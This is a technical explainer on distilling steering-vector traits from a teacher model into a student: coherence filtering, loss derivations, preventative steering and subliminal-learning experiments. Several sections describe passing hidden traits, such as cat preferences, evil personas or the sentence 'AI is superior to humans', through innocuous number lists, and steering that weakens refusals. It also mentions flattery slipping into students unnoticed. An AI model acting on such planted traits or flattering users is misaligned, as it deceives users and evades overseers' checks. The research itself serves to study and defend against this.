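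Filtering helps only if steering damages some answers more than others. An average coherence of 80 could mean that most answers score 95 and a few score 20, in which case a threshold of 50 separates them. But it could also mean that every answer is slightly off and scores 80, so that any threshold removes either all of them or none. The developer needs to see the spread of the scores before choosing a threshold.

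### When the rejected answers cluster

The overall acceptance rate of 0.7 in the worked example does not show which prompts had their answers rejected. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 prompts at the high strength were mathematics questions, and all 300 rejected answers were to these questions. The acceptance rate is then 0.25 for mathematics and 1 for everything else, and mathematics falls from 40% of the prompts to 14% of the training set.

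Of the 0.36 nats, about 0.16 come from the changed mix of prompts and about 0.20 from the changed answers. On mathematics prompts, the target is −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats from the teacher, while on all other prompts it is exactly the teacher's distribution. The student gets 600 cheerful answers about wine, trains and taxes, and 100 about algebra. Those 100 are also a poor sample, because they probably include the easiest questions and the answers that the vector affected least. A student trained on them might stop being cheerful when a prompt contains an equation, and an evaluation on everyday questions wouldn't reveal this.

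If no single α suits every prompt, as the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts, clustering is likely. It could easily occur in mathematics, where one wrong symbol can ruin an answer, whereas an odd word in casual chat does little harm.

The filter also biases the training data towards short answers. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the answer incoherent, about 90% of 100-token answers pass the filter, but only 37% of 1,000-token answers do. The student then learns to be brief as well as cheerful.

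The developer can restore the mix of topics by sampling each prompt until an answer is accepted. At an acceptance rate of 0.25, this takes four samples on average, and 94% of prompts will have an accepted answer within ten. The 1.39 nats on mathematics remain, because the judge still selects the answers. Lowering α for mathematics prompts addresses the low acceptance rate itself, but weakens the trait on those prompts.

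Another option is to lower the coherence threshold when the filter rejects too many samples. Heyman and Vandeputte do this in their tests on formatting and language instructions, such as answering in Hindi or without commas. If fewer than 20 training examples of an instruction pass the threshold, they use the 20 most coherent examples that followed the instruction. This keeps every instruction in the training data, but the instructions that damage the text most get the least coherent examples. For training a student, sampling more is better, since a steered teacher can always produce more answers.

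### Errors by the judge

It is much worse for a judge to accept a bad answer, which puts garbled text into the training set, than to reject a good one, which only wastes a sample.

As the steering strength increases, incoherent answers make up a larger share of the accepted samples, even if the judge stays equally accurate. Suppose a hypothetical judge accepts 95% of coherent answers and 10% of incoherent ones. At the low strength it accepts about 903 coherent answers and 5 incoherent ones, so 0.6% of the training set is incoherent. At the high strength it accepts 665 and 30, and the share rises to 4.3%. If the developer raised α until only 100 answers in 1,000 were coherent, the judge would accept 95 coherent answers and 90 incoherent ones, so a filter can extend the usable range of α only to a limited extent.

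Izawa and colleagues report that the scores from their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, are consistent with human ratings. This is good evidence for trusting averages over hundreds of answers, but filtering depends on the decision about each answer. Those decisions are least reliable near the threshold, so a developer should read the answers that score close to it by hand.

Some errors come from the judge's instructions. The coherence prompt in *Persona Vectors* reserves its top score of 100 for answers without hallucinations, but also allows a completely incorrect answer to get 100. A judge could therefore reasonably give a confident falsehood a high or a low score. This matters most if the developer wants to study hallucination, because the coherence filter may reject the answers that show it best.

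The scale's reference to "valid English" is also a problem. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered models to answer in other languages, they had to change "valid English" to "a valid language" at the bottom of the scale. A developer distilling a pirate persona or a regional dialect should check this wording too.

The reverse filter of Blank and colleagues shows how a judge can flag too much. Its instructions list numbers that might hint at cats: 9 for nine lives, 4 for paws, 18 for hours of sleep and 24 for whiskers. Ten random whole numbers below 100 have a one-in-three chance of including at least one of these, so a judge that follows the list literally would flag many sequences that have nothing to do with cats. This is acceptable for their purpose, because they need to remove every visible hint of cats and can easily generate more numbers. A coherence judge this strict would be harmful if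 it mainly rejected samples on one topic.

### Why perplexity is a poor filter for a new trait

Perplexity under the unsteered reference model looks like an attractive alternative to a judge. The developer runs each answer through the reference model, averages the negative log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and takes the exponential. Garbled text should be improbable and so get a high score. The developer already has the reference model and avoids the risk of writing a faulty judge prompt.

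The trouble is that cheerful text is also improbable under the reference model, or there would be no need to steer. Write p₀ for the reference model and p for the steered teacher. For any answer y,

−ln p₀(y | x) = −ln p(y | x) + ln( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )

The last term is how much steering raised the answer's log-probability. If the teacher is equally likely to give two answers, the one that steering promoted more has the higher loss under the reference model, so a perplexity filter rejects it first.

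Suppose a 60-token answer contains ten cheerful tokens and steering made each of them eight times more likely. Those ten tokens add 10 × ln 8 = 20.8 nats to the total loss, or 0.35 per token, which multiplies the perplexity by 1.41. A few garbled words in an otherwise plain answer might add less. Looping text may even pass the filter easily, since a phrase that has already occurred three times is easy to predict.

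Izawa and colleagues found that perplexity tracked coherence better in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Llama, perplexity rose sharply when they amplified a trait, roughly following the loss of coherence. In Qwen, it rose about equally whether they amplified or suppressed the trait, even though coherence fell more steeply under amplification. A developer would need a coherence judge anyway to check which pattern a given model shows.

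Perplexity is more useful when the wanted behaviour is the model's normal one. Herbster and colleagues steered a model with a malicious system prompt back towards compassion, then measured the loss of its answers under the unsteered model with a good system prompt. The loss was lowest at the steering strengths they had chosen for trait and coherence. The steering moved the text closer to what this reference model would write, so improbable answers were mostly bad ones. The same may hold when a developer wants to distill a bad habit out of a model.

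### What a coherence filter leaves in

A coherence filter doesn't select for the trait. A plain list of cold water, salt and detergent is perfectly coherent, and it passes. Whether filtering raises or lowers the trait depends on how the two scores vary together. If s is 1 for a cheerful answer and 0 for any other,

share cheerful after filtering = share cheerful before + Cov(s, a) / Z

In the worked example, suppose that all 300 rejected answers at the high strength were cheerful as well as garbled. Filtering would then lower the share of cheerful answers from 86% to 80%. This slightly weakens the trait that the developer wants to distill, and the loss is larger if the vector produces the trait mainly in answers that it also makes incoherent. A developer should record the trait scores of both rejected and accepted answers.

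The filter also preserves steering's other effects on the accepted text. It multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same number, so if steering made one coherent answer three times as likely as another, it is still three times as likely in the training data. Those preferences can carry a trait that no reader would notice. Morgulis and Hewitt recovered a close match to the teacher's steering vector from only number sequences that had passed their format check. Filtering therefore can't repair a bad vector. If the cheerful assistant's vector also makes the model flatter its users, a judge may catch the open flattery, but slight shifts in word choice will reach the student.

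### The missing comparison

The most direct way to measure what filtering contributes is to train one student on filtered answers from a steered teacher and another on unfiltered ones. The main experiments of Morgulis and Hewitt and of Blank and colleagues don't make this comparison. Their filters check number sequences, where a broken sample is easy to define, so even an unfiltered control would provide little evidence about filtering garbled prose. The weekend project *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights* trained a student on unfiltered answers, but its figures are too doubtful to compare with results from filtered training.

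Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that training only on successful answers may let the trained module surpass the prompting it imitates. On persona traits, at equal coherence, their best steering modules scored 83.9 against 71.6 for prompting in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and about one point higher than prompting in the two Llama models. Filtering may have contributed, but they also adjusted the modules' strength to match the coherence of prompting, and the larger gain appeared in only one model.

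A fair test would need at least three students. One would learn from filtered answers generated at a high steering strength, one from unfiltered answers at the same strength, and one from unfiltered answers at a strength low enough to need no filter. All three should get the same number of answers and the same mix of prompts, since differences in either would affect the comparison. The third student matters most to a developer because lowering α is the obvious alternative to filtering and takes no extra work.

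## Why training on steered text reproduces the steering

The student learns to behave as if steered even though it is trained only on the teacher's text, without the vector. This happens because the loss is lowest when the student matches the steered teacher, the student's weights can reproduce the vector's effect, and gradient descent pushes them towards doing so, at least when the steering is weak.

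### Fine-tuning as KL minimisation

Let q(y | x) be the distribution of the training answers. Without a filter this is the steered teacher's own distribution, and with one it is the filtered version. For a student with distribution P, the average SFT loss over answers sampled from q is

− Σ q(y | x) ln P(y | x) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ P)

H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how unpredictable the answers are. This entropy doesn't depend on the student, so training can lower the average loss only by lowering the KL divergence from teacher to student, and the loss is lowest when the two match. SFT on samples therefore has the same optimum as training on the teacher's full probabilities, but the samples give a noisier estimate of that optimum.

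The divergence over a whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

KL(q ‖ P) = Σₜ E[ KL( q(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ P(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ) ], with the earlier tokens y₍<ₜ₎ drawn from q

The loss thus compares the two models only on the teacher's answers to the training prompts. If no training prompt concerns tax, a student that writes cheerfully about wine and gloomily about tax has the same loss as one that writes cheerfully about both. The formula also assumes unlimited samples. With 5,000 answers and ten passes over them, a student can lower its loss by memorising the answers. To detect this, the developer can hold back some of the teacher's answers from training and measure the loss on those.

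### A constant vector is a bias

Each layer of the model finishes with a matrix multiplication, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. If x is the input to that multiplication, W the weight matrix and b the bias, then steering gives

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

A model with b + αv in place of b is therefore identical to the steered teacher, at any strength and on every prompt. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) uses this to put several methods into one formula, (W + ΔW)x + (b + Δb). Steering changes only b, LoRA changes only W, and ordinary fine-tuning of a layer can change both. A developer could edit the bias by hand, but the equivalence matters here because it means that a student with zero divergence from an unfiltered teacher exists.

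The equivalence between a steering vector and a bias depends on the model's architecture. A tuned bias normally acts before the layer's output is added to the residual stream, and a steering vector acts after, so the gradients flow differently, as *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out. If the layer's output is added unchanged, the sum is the same either way. But some models, including Gemma 3, normalise the output first, which also rescales the bias. Many models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, have no bias at this point, so a student trained with LoRA has to approximate one through its weight matrices.

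LoRA adds BAx to the layer's output. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) rewrites this as a sum of terms vᵢ(cᵢᵀx), where the vᵢ are the columns of B and the cᵢ are the rows of A. Each vᵢ is a steering direction, and cᵢᵀx is its strength, which depends on the input. A single term can imitate αv if v₁ = v and c₁ᵀx is close to α on every input. This is possible if the inputs have a large part in common. If μ is their average, then c₁ = αμ/‖μ‖² gives an average strength of exactly α, and the strength varies from token to token only as much as the inputs vary along μ.

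LoRAs often end up adding something close to a constant vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 LoRAs on single layers of Gemma 3 12B. In one task the model learned always to take the risky option, and in another it learned to compute a function known only by a codename. They recorded what the LoRA added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the LoRA was using little more than one of its 64 available directions. Steering the original model with the average of the added vectors also reproduced the function task, though less reliably than the LoRA did. Cosine similarity ignores length, and its absolute value ignores sign, so the strength and sign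 of the added vector could still have varied with the input.

The training text in those experiments did not come from a steered model. If fine-tuning learns a nearly constant vector even then, it should do so at least as readily on text from a model steered with a constant vector. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) provides some further support. In its reinforcement learning experiments on maths problems, trained vectors matched full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset, and LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps.

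### The push on the activations

It remains to show that training moves the weights towards this solution. The derivation below is first-order, meaning that it keeps only terms proportional to α. It assumes that α is small, that the student starts as the reference model, and that the teacher adds αv at one position only, the one from which the model predicts the next token. The symbols are:

- h, the reference model's residual stream at that position and layer;
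- p and q, the next-token probabilities of the reference model and of the steered teacher, each written as a vector with one entry per token;
- J, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to h, where the logits are the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities, so that a small change d in h changes the logits by Jd;
- diag p, the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is pᵢpⱼ.

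Steering changes the logits by about αJv. A small change Δz in the logits changes the probabilities by (diag p − ppᵀ)Δz, so

q − p ≈ α(diag p − ppᵀ)Jv

The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logits, averaged over the tokens the teacher might write, is p − q. The chain rule turns this into a gradient of Jᵀ(p − q) with respect to h. Gradient descent moves the opposite way, so it pushes h along

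Jᵀ(q − p) ≈ αJᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)Jv = αFv, where F = Jᵀ(diag p − ppᵀ)J

F is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how much the next-token distribution changes when h moves in a given direction. The push is along Fv, which usually differs from v, because F enlarges the directions that affect the next token and shrinks those that don't. Its component along v can never be negative, however. Writing u = Jv for the change in each token's logit,

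vᵀFv = Σ pₖuₖ² − (Σ pₖuₖ)²

This is the variance of the logit changes under the reference model's probabilities. It is zero only when v changes every logit by the same amount, in which case steering does not affect the next token. In all other cases, training on the teacher's text pushes the student's activations towards v on average.

The derivation doesn't require v to have any meaning, so a random vector should transfer too, and random vectors did transfer in Blank and colleagues' experiments. The derivation also extends to a teacher that steers every position, if the activations of all positions are stacked into one long vector. In that case, only the sum of the pushes along v across positions has to be non-negative, so the push at a single position can be negative.

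Training changes h only by changing the weights. For a bias b this makes no difference, because b and h have the same gradient. For the matrix W, let g be the push on h and η the step size. A step of gradient descent adds ηgxᵀ to W, which changes the layer's output on another prompt with input x′ by ηg(x · x′). A step taken on the wine question therefore also shifts the activations on a tax question along g, in proportion to the inner product of the two inputs. If inputs have a large part in common, this inner product is mostly positive, and the shift spreads to topics that training never covered. This describes plain gradient descent. Real training mostly uses adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, and researchers disagree about whether transfer depends on that.

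The derivation implies that moving the reference model's activations slightly along v should make the teacher's text more probable. Blank and colleagues checked this with a teacher given a system prompt to love cats. They approximated the prompt by a vector and added it to the reference model in every layer, but only at the marker that opens the answer. The loss on the teacher's number sequences fell from 0.7273 to 0.6823 nats per token. Restoring the actual prompt would have lowered the loss by 0.141, so the vector accounts for about a third of the prompt's effect on the loss. The share should be larger for a teacher steered by the vector instead of a prompt.

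### One token, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives a cheerful word a probability of 0.05 at some point in an answer. The word's log-odds are ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. Steering adds 2, raising them to −0.94, so the teacher writes the word with probability 0.28.

Out of 100 of the teacher's samples at this point, about 28 contain the word. Each of these pushes the word's logit in the student up by 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and each of the other 72 pushes it down by 0.05. The total is 26.6 − 3.6 = 23, or 0.23 per sample, which is the difference between the teacher's probability of 0.28 and the student's 0.05. Once the student's probability reaches 0.15, the average push falls to 0.13, and at 0.28 the samples with and without the word cancel out.

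The first-order formula would have put the initial gap at 0.05 × 0.95 × 2 = 0.095, less than half its real size. If steering had added only 0.2 to the log-odds, the formula would have given 0.0095, close to the true gap of 0.0104. The derivation therefore predicts the size of the push poorly at the strengths developers use, but it predicts the direction better. As long as the logits respond linearly to v, the push along v stays positive at any strength, because raising α can only raise the average of u under the steered probabilities.

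### Steering during training

The same reasoning covers a developer who leaves a vector on while the student trains. Suppose the training answers come from a teacher at strength α, the student's training pass runs with the vector at strength β, and the student's weights contribute a shift δ of their own. For small shifts, the divergence is about

½ (αv − βv − δ)ᵀ F (αv − βv − δ)

It is smallest at δ = (α − β)v. The weights learn whatever part of the steering the training pass doesn't already supply.

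| Strength in the data | Strength in the training pass | Predicted shift in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | αv, which is ordinary distillation |
| α | α | none |
| α | more than α | away from the trait |
| 0 | β | −βv |

In preventative steering, a developer who has to fine-tune on data showing an unwanted trait adds the trait's vector during training and removes it afterwards. Adding an "evil" vector while the student trains keeps the trait out of its weights, and at high enough strength pushes them in the opposite direction, whereas adding the vector while the teacher generates the training text puts the trait into the student's weights.

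Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) study this most closely in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers, with and without an evil vector at layer 20. The model trained without the vector had an evil score of 91.7, while the one trained with it at a strength of 2 scored 33.3.

They also measured the push on the activations before training, as the cosine similarity between the descent direction and the evil vector. It was +0.0122 with the vector off and −0.0214 with it on, the change of sign that the formula predicts when β exceeds α. Both cosines are tiny. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.017, so the push on any one token is mostly in other directions. The small component along the evil vector builds up over training because it keeps the same sign.

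A prompted model wrote the malicious answers, so they have no true α. As a substitute, we can use the strength at which the vector best predicts them. Of the strengths that Grant and colleagues tried, 0.75 gave the lowest loss, and the push along the vector changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. With α at 0.75, the formula predicts a shift of +0.75v for the model trained without the vector and −1.25v for the one trained with it. After training, the first model's activations along the vector were 5.7 above the original model's, and the second's were 7.0 below. The signs match the prediction. The ratio of the second shift to the first is −1.2 rather than the predicted −1.7, which is reasonably close for a first-order argument applied at a strength of 2.

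The formula also implies that training ends at the same point wherever the model starts. If a model has already learned the trait, adding the vector overshoots the data, and training should pull the model back to the same (α − β)v. Grant and colleagues continued training an already evil model on the same evil answers with the vector on. At a strength of 2, its evil score ended 61.0 points below that of a model trained further without the vector. At every strength they tried from both starting points, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the increase that the vector prevented in a fresh model.

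The fit to behaviour is worse. A model whose activations have moved away from evil should be no more evil than the original, which scored about zero, but this one scored 33.3. At a strength of 1, already above the best-fitting 0.75, the score was 63.3, and it fell to 2.8 only at a strength of 9. So some of the trait must be getting into the weights through other directions. One of their controls supports this. When they deleted the component of the gradient along the evil vector at every layer, with no steering, one pass of training still produced a score of 89.6, compared with 90.0 for normal training.

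That component is still powerful. Forcing it to point away from evil throughout the same training gave a score of 0.5, and forcing it to point towards evil while training on harmless answers gave 97.7. Forcing it towards evil also badly damaged coherence, so these runs show the direction of the effect but little about its size. The most likely explanation is that malicious answers from a prompted model differ from ordinary ones in many ways, and the vector captures only some of them. Before filtering, the vector is the only difference between a steered teacher's answers and ordinary ones, so the (α − β) rule should hold better for them, though Grant and colleagues didn't train on such answers.

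Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place. This is consistent with the formula, since a random vector r changes the prediction to αv − βr and leaves the αv term unchanged.

Prompts can play the same role as the vector. Grant and colleagues put instructions to be evil in front of the training questions. After they removed the instructions, the score was 31.6 if the instructions had been drawn at random from a set of three, and 1.7 if they had used one fixed instruction. This is another reason to keep requests for cheerfulness out of the training prompts for a student that is meant to be cheerful.

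### Training on the model's own answers

The last row of the table is the cleanest test of the formula. If the reference model writes its own training answers without steering, α is zero and the model has nothing to learn from ordinary fine-tuning. Training with the vector on should then lower the trait below the model's starting level.

Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi reported this experiment in a 2025 post, *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer medical questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers while steering it towards evil, sycophancy or hallucination at every layer. Without steering, the training did not bring out any of the traits. With steering, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero. Evil was near zero to begin with and stayed there. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

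For two of the traits, this is what −βv predicts. The evil result neither supports nor contradicts the prediction, because the score has no room to fall. The post reports no run with a random vector, so any disturbance during training might have made the model less sycophantic. The random vector's failure in the evil experiments makes that less likely. A score that bottoms out at zero also can't show whether the shift grows in proportion to β.

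Another experiment in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* tests whether the vector removes only its own component and leaves the model to learn the rest of the data. Chen and Arditi taught the same model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 questions and answers. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Steering towards hallucination during training, at a strength of 1.25, kept hallucination at its original level, and accuracy was 79%. Fine-tuning normally and then steering away from hallucination at run time required a strength of 2 to reach that level, and accuracy fell to 37%. Steering during training therefore let the model learn most of the facts, but accuracy was 14 points lower than with plain fine-tuning, which suggests that the hallucination vector overlaps with whatever lets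 a model state something it has only just learned.

Overlap of this kind can be large. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers while steering towards hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the strongest steering lowered the hallucination score from near the top of the scale to 77.3%. Over the same range of steering strengths, the share of harmful HarmBench requests that the model complied with fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Fine-tuning on hallucinations had apparently weakened the model's tendency to refuse, and the vector preserved refusals far better than it prevented hallucination. Each setting was run only once, but the pattern held in all three models. Distillation from a teacher steered with such a vector could therefore affect refusals too.

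### Where the argument weakens

A student with b + αv matches the unfiltered teacher at any α, so the loss still favours it under strong steering, but the simple derivation of how training gets there fails. Xu and colleagues tracked the log-odds of an answer that shows a trait against a matched answer that doesn't, in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The log-odds rose linearly at small steering strengths, then bent and levelled off. The model's ability to produce a valid answer of either kind was highest near zero strength and declined from there. They attribute both effects to activations leaving the region that the later layers learned to handle. Where the log-odds level off, two teachers with quite different α write text with much the same amount of the trait, and a student can't recover α from the text.

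A similar limit applies on the student's side. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) split a LoRA's effect on the activations into a term proportional to the LoRA's scale and a remainder. Their bound on the remainder grows with the square of the scale, so doubling the scale can quadruple the error. The proportional term also depends on the prompt, so to get a single steering vector they average it over a set of activations. That average is accurate only if the term varies little from prompt to prompt.

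F also changes with context, so a direction that has a large effect at one token may have none at another. Training determines the student's shift only along directions that have an effect at some training token. Any shift δ with F(αv − δ) = 0 throughout the training data fits as well as αv. This may be why, when Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors directly, different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other and to the vector built by subtraction. A student can reproduce a teacher's text without shifting its activations exactly along v, although Blank and colleagues found that the shift in theirs aligned substantially with v.

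A constant shift also doesn't guarantee constant behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a vector on examples in which the model takes risks if a trigger phrase is present and plays safe otherwise. They added the vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was present. The steered model still distinguished the two cases almost perfectly on held-out examples of the same kind, apparently because the vector changed what the last token attended to. So even a student that has learned αv exactly may be cheerful in some contexts and not others, as its teacher would be.

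Filtering the steered model's answers changes the probability of each word in a way that no fixed vector quite reproduces. So if the filter rejects many answers, the student that best fits the remaining ones no longer behaves as if steered.

The KL argument gives no guarantee on unfamiliar prompts, where the student's behaviour depends on how the shift generalizes. The term ηg(x · x′) suggests that the shift should carry over most to prompts whose activations resemble those in training. Grant and colleagues trained all their models with one system prompt and evaluated them with another, which is a mild test of this. The model trained on evil answers without a defence, which is the closer parallel to a distilled student, lost only 6.7 of its 91.7 points. The model trained with the vector active fell from 33.3 to 4.8, so most of the evil it had learned despite the vector was tied to the original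 prompt. A developer can guard against this dependence by varying the system prompt in the training data, and should also test the student with system prompts it was not trained on.

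## Experiments with students of steered teachers

Three groups published experiments in 2026 in which students trained on text from steered teachers. The teachers mostly wrote lists of numbers, because the researchers wanted to explain subliminal learning. A list such as "345, 210, 789" has no cheerful words for a student to copy. A student that becomes cheerful after training on thousands of these lists must have learned cheerfulness from slight shifts in which numbers the teacher chose. Number lists are therefore a demanding test of whether training on steered text reproduces the steering, but a poor guide to how cheerful or coherent a student would be after training on ordinary answers.

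### Thirteen vectors in one model

Blank and colleagues made thirteen vectors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Seven came from pairs of prompts that differed only in an added instruction, such as "respond in pirate speak". The vectors for happiness, pirate speech, Shakespearean English, nature and conciseness strongly changed the model's ordinary answers, but Gen-Z slang and baby talk appeared in fewer than 20% of the answers steered toward them. Of the other six vectors, three were random directions and three were picked at random from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many directions, each ideally standing for one feature of the text.

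Every steering vector was scaled to length one, so α is the distance that steering moves the residual stream. α was 40 for happiness and the random vectors, and 150 for Shakespearean English. The code added the vector at one layer while the teacher read the prompt, but not while it wrote its numbers, so the vector could affect the numbers only through attention to the altered prompt.

The researchers trained three students on each teacher's 100,000 number lists. To see whether a student had learned the vector, they measured activation alignment, the cosine similarity between the vector v and the average shift that training caused:

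alignment = cos( v, E[ h_student(x) − h_reference(x) ] )

Within the first 1,000 training steps, alignment passed 0.5 for every vector, including the random ones, which is far more than chance would produce. In parallel experiments with prompted teachers, students trained on ordinary number lists had an alignment of only about 0.1 with the teachers' vectors, so training on number lists in general doesn't explain the result. But a cosine of 0.5 means that only a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along v, so the students learned a good deal besides the vector.

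The students also gave their teacher's text a higher probability than the reference model did. This held for new number lists and for the steered model's answers to ordinary prompts, which the students had never seen.

Behaviour changed less consistently than activations. A judge model compared each student's answers to ordinary questions with those of the reference model. For the five strong vectors, the students' answers shifted towards the trait, with larger shifts for vectors that steered the reference model more effectively. Gen-Z slang and baby talk did not transfer, although those students' activations also moved along the vector. A developer can therefore use the alignment between the activation shift and the vector to check that the student has learned the vector, but has to test for the trait separately.

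### Adding and removing the vector

Blank and colleagues tested whether the learned shift causes the behaviour, which alignment doesn't show, by adding and removing vectors. In most of these experiments, the teacher had a system prompt telling it to love cats. The teacher's vector was the average change in activations caused by the prompt, and the student's vector was the average change caused by training.

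The researchers dropped the system prompt and steered the reference model with the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers. The resulting students named the cat as their favourite animal about 20 times as often as the reference model did, across several LoRA settings. When the researchers kept the prompt but removed the vector from the teacher's activations, the students acquired almost no preference for cats.

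Steering the reference model with the student's vector, without any training, made it favour cats. Resetting the student's activations along that vector to the reference model's values removed more than half of the student's preference.

The results were similar for a teacher fine-tuned, rather than prompted, to love cats. Students of the fine-tuned teacher chose cats 19.2% of the time. Students trained on numbers from a model steered with the teacher's vector acquired 50% of that preference. Steering the reference model with the student's vector reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing that vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

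These tests are good evidence that one direction carries much of the effect, though they somewhat favor that conclusion because the researchers chose the layer and strength separately for each test. Some of the preference remained in Qwen after they removed the student's vector, and they don't claim that the vector explains all of it.

### Which traits transfer, and to which models

Some animals transferred much better than others. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often steering made the reference model name the animal, and how often a student of the corresponding prompted teacher named it. The two rates had a correlation of 0.752. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those four transferred. Steering worked well for peacocks, but they did not transfer after two passes over the data. They did after ten, so a failure to transfer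 can mean too little training.

The teachers in this comparison were prompted, but the thirteen-vector experiment suggests the same for steered ones. A developer who tests the teacher for the trait before training should include questions where the trait would be wrong. When Blank and colleagues steered too strongly, the models named the target animal even as their least favourite. In tests on two further models, they therefore limited the strength so that this happened less than 10% of the time.

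The student also has to be a copy of the teacher's reference model. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on number lists from a teacher with seven billion weights, whose preference for cats again came from a prompt.

| Student | Names cats before training | Names cats after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3 billion | 8.2% | 4.5% |
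| 7 billion (same model as the teacher) | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14 billion | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The 67.7% is an average over six runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 49.0% to 86.4%. No other size showed a clear gain. Transfer between Qwen and OLMo, a model from a different developer, also failed in both directions for cats, dogs and tigers. Cloud, Le and colleagues had already reported in *Subliminal Learning* that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model.

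Blank and colleagues explain this by dividing a vector's effects into two kinds. A cat vector makes the word "cat" more likely, which any model could learn from. It also makes certain numbers more likely because of accidental connections within a particular model. Filtered number lists contain only these accidental effects, which differ between models. In line with this, steering Qwen with its own cat vector made Qwen's number lists easier for Qwen to predict, while OLMo's vectors made Qwen's lists harder for OLMo to predict.

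Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested the idea of accidental connections by adding random noise to a model's weights to create more of them. They used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise made the change in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. It should have weakened the transfer if the numbers carried the trait through learned associations, such as nine for a cat's nine lives. The result fits the idea of accidental connections, but noise might also make a model easier to change by fine-tuning. Hadley and Gultepe ran only one version of the experiment and don't claim to have settled the cause.

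A developer who trains on ordinary answers depends much less on these accidents. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes transferring favourable views of the UK, Catholicism and Stalin between model families through normal-looking text. A different model trained on cheerful answers would probably become cheerful too, but only a copy of the reference model should also learn the effects of steering that aren't visible in the text, including unwanted ones.

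### Trained vectors and the layers they affect

Morgulis and Hewitt used stronger teachers. They trained each vector for 100 steps to make the model give a chosen response, either the name of an animal or a sentence such as "AI is superior to humans". They tested nine animals and eight sentences, four times each, in Phi-3-mini, Llama 3.2 3B, DeepSeek 7B and the Qwen model that Blank and colleagues used. For comparison, they trained students on number lists from prompted teachers and from the unmodified model.

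Students of steered teachers named the target animal more often than students of prompted teachers in all four models. Prompting produced meaningful transfer only in Qwen. Target sentences transferred more weakly than target animals. Steering the teacher consistently raised the student's probability of producing the target sentence, which prompting had failed to do, but the probability stayed fairly low. Morgulis and Hewitt attribute this to the student's existing habits and safety training, which keep it from stating the sentence openly.

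Some of the steered teachers' advantage over the prompted teachers may come from stronger steering, so their success doesn't by itself show that a vector transfers better than a prompt. Morgulis and Hewitt used the largest steering strength at which the teacher could still write number lists, while each prompted teacher had a single fixed prompt.

They also tested whether the student's shift appears in the same layers as the teacher's steering. They steered the teacher over a band of layers and moved the start of the band to later layers in five steps. In all four models, the layer where the student's alignment peaked also moved later. When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the student's activations generally moved the opposite way. So the number lists carried information about the vector's direction, its sign and roughly where it acted.

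Morgulis and Hewitt measured alignment on questions about the target, requests for numbers and unrelated questions such as how to defrost a freezer. Alignment was strong on all three. This matters for a cheerful assistant because a shift learned on one kind of text can appear on prompts unrelated to the training data. The developer can't infer the size of the shift from this result, since cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors.

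### Recovering the vector from the data

If number lists encode a vector, it should be possible to recover it from them. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the reference model's weights and trained one new vector, along with its strength and the band of layers it acted on, to make the steered teacher's number lists more likely. The training never used the original vector.

The recovered vectors resembled the originals in every model. Averaging the reported cosine similarities over the nine animals gives 0.75 in DeepSeek, 0.68 in Phi, 0.67 in Qwen and 0.52 in Llama. Similarity varied more across the sentences. In Qwen, it was 0.968 for "AI is superior to humans" but 0.155 for a sentence about everything being hopeless. The same procedure gave similarities near zero on numbers from an unsteered model.

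To interpret a recovered vector, Morgulis and Hewitt steered the reference model with it at a range of strengths and asked the model short questions such as "Who are you?". GPT-4o read the answers and guessed the trait without knowing the target. A judge model rated each guess from 0 to 3. The average rating was at least 2 for every animal in every model, and Morgulis and Hewitt regard a 2 as about enough to identify the target.

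Recovery worked partly because the new vector had the same form as the old one, a single direction added across a band of layers. It failed in early attempts on data from prompted teachers. It also depended on a minor setting, the numerical precision used in training, so a failed recovery doesn't prove that the data carry no vector.

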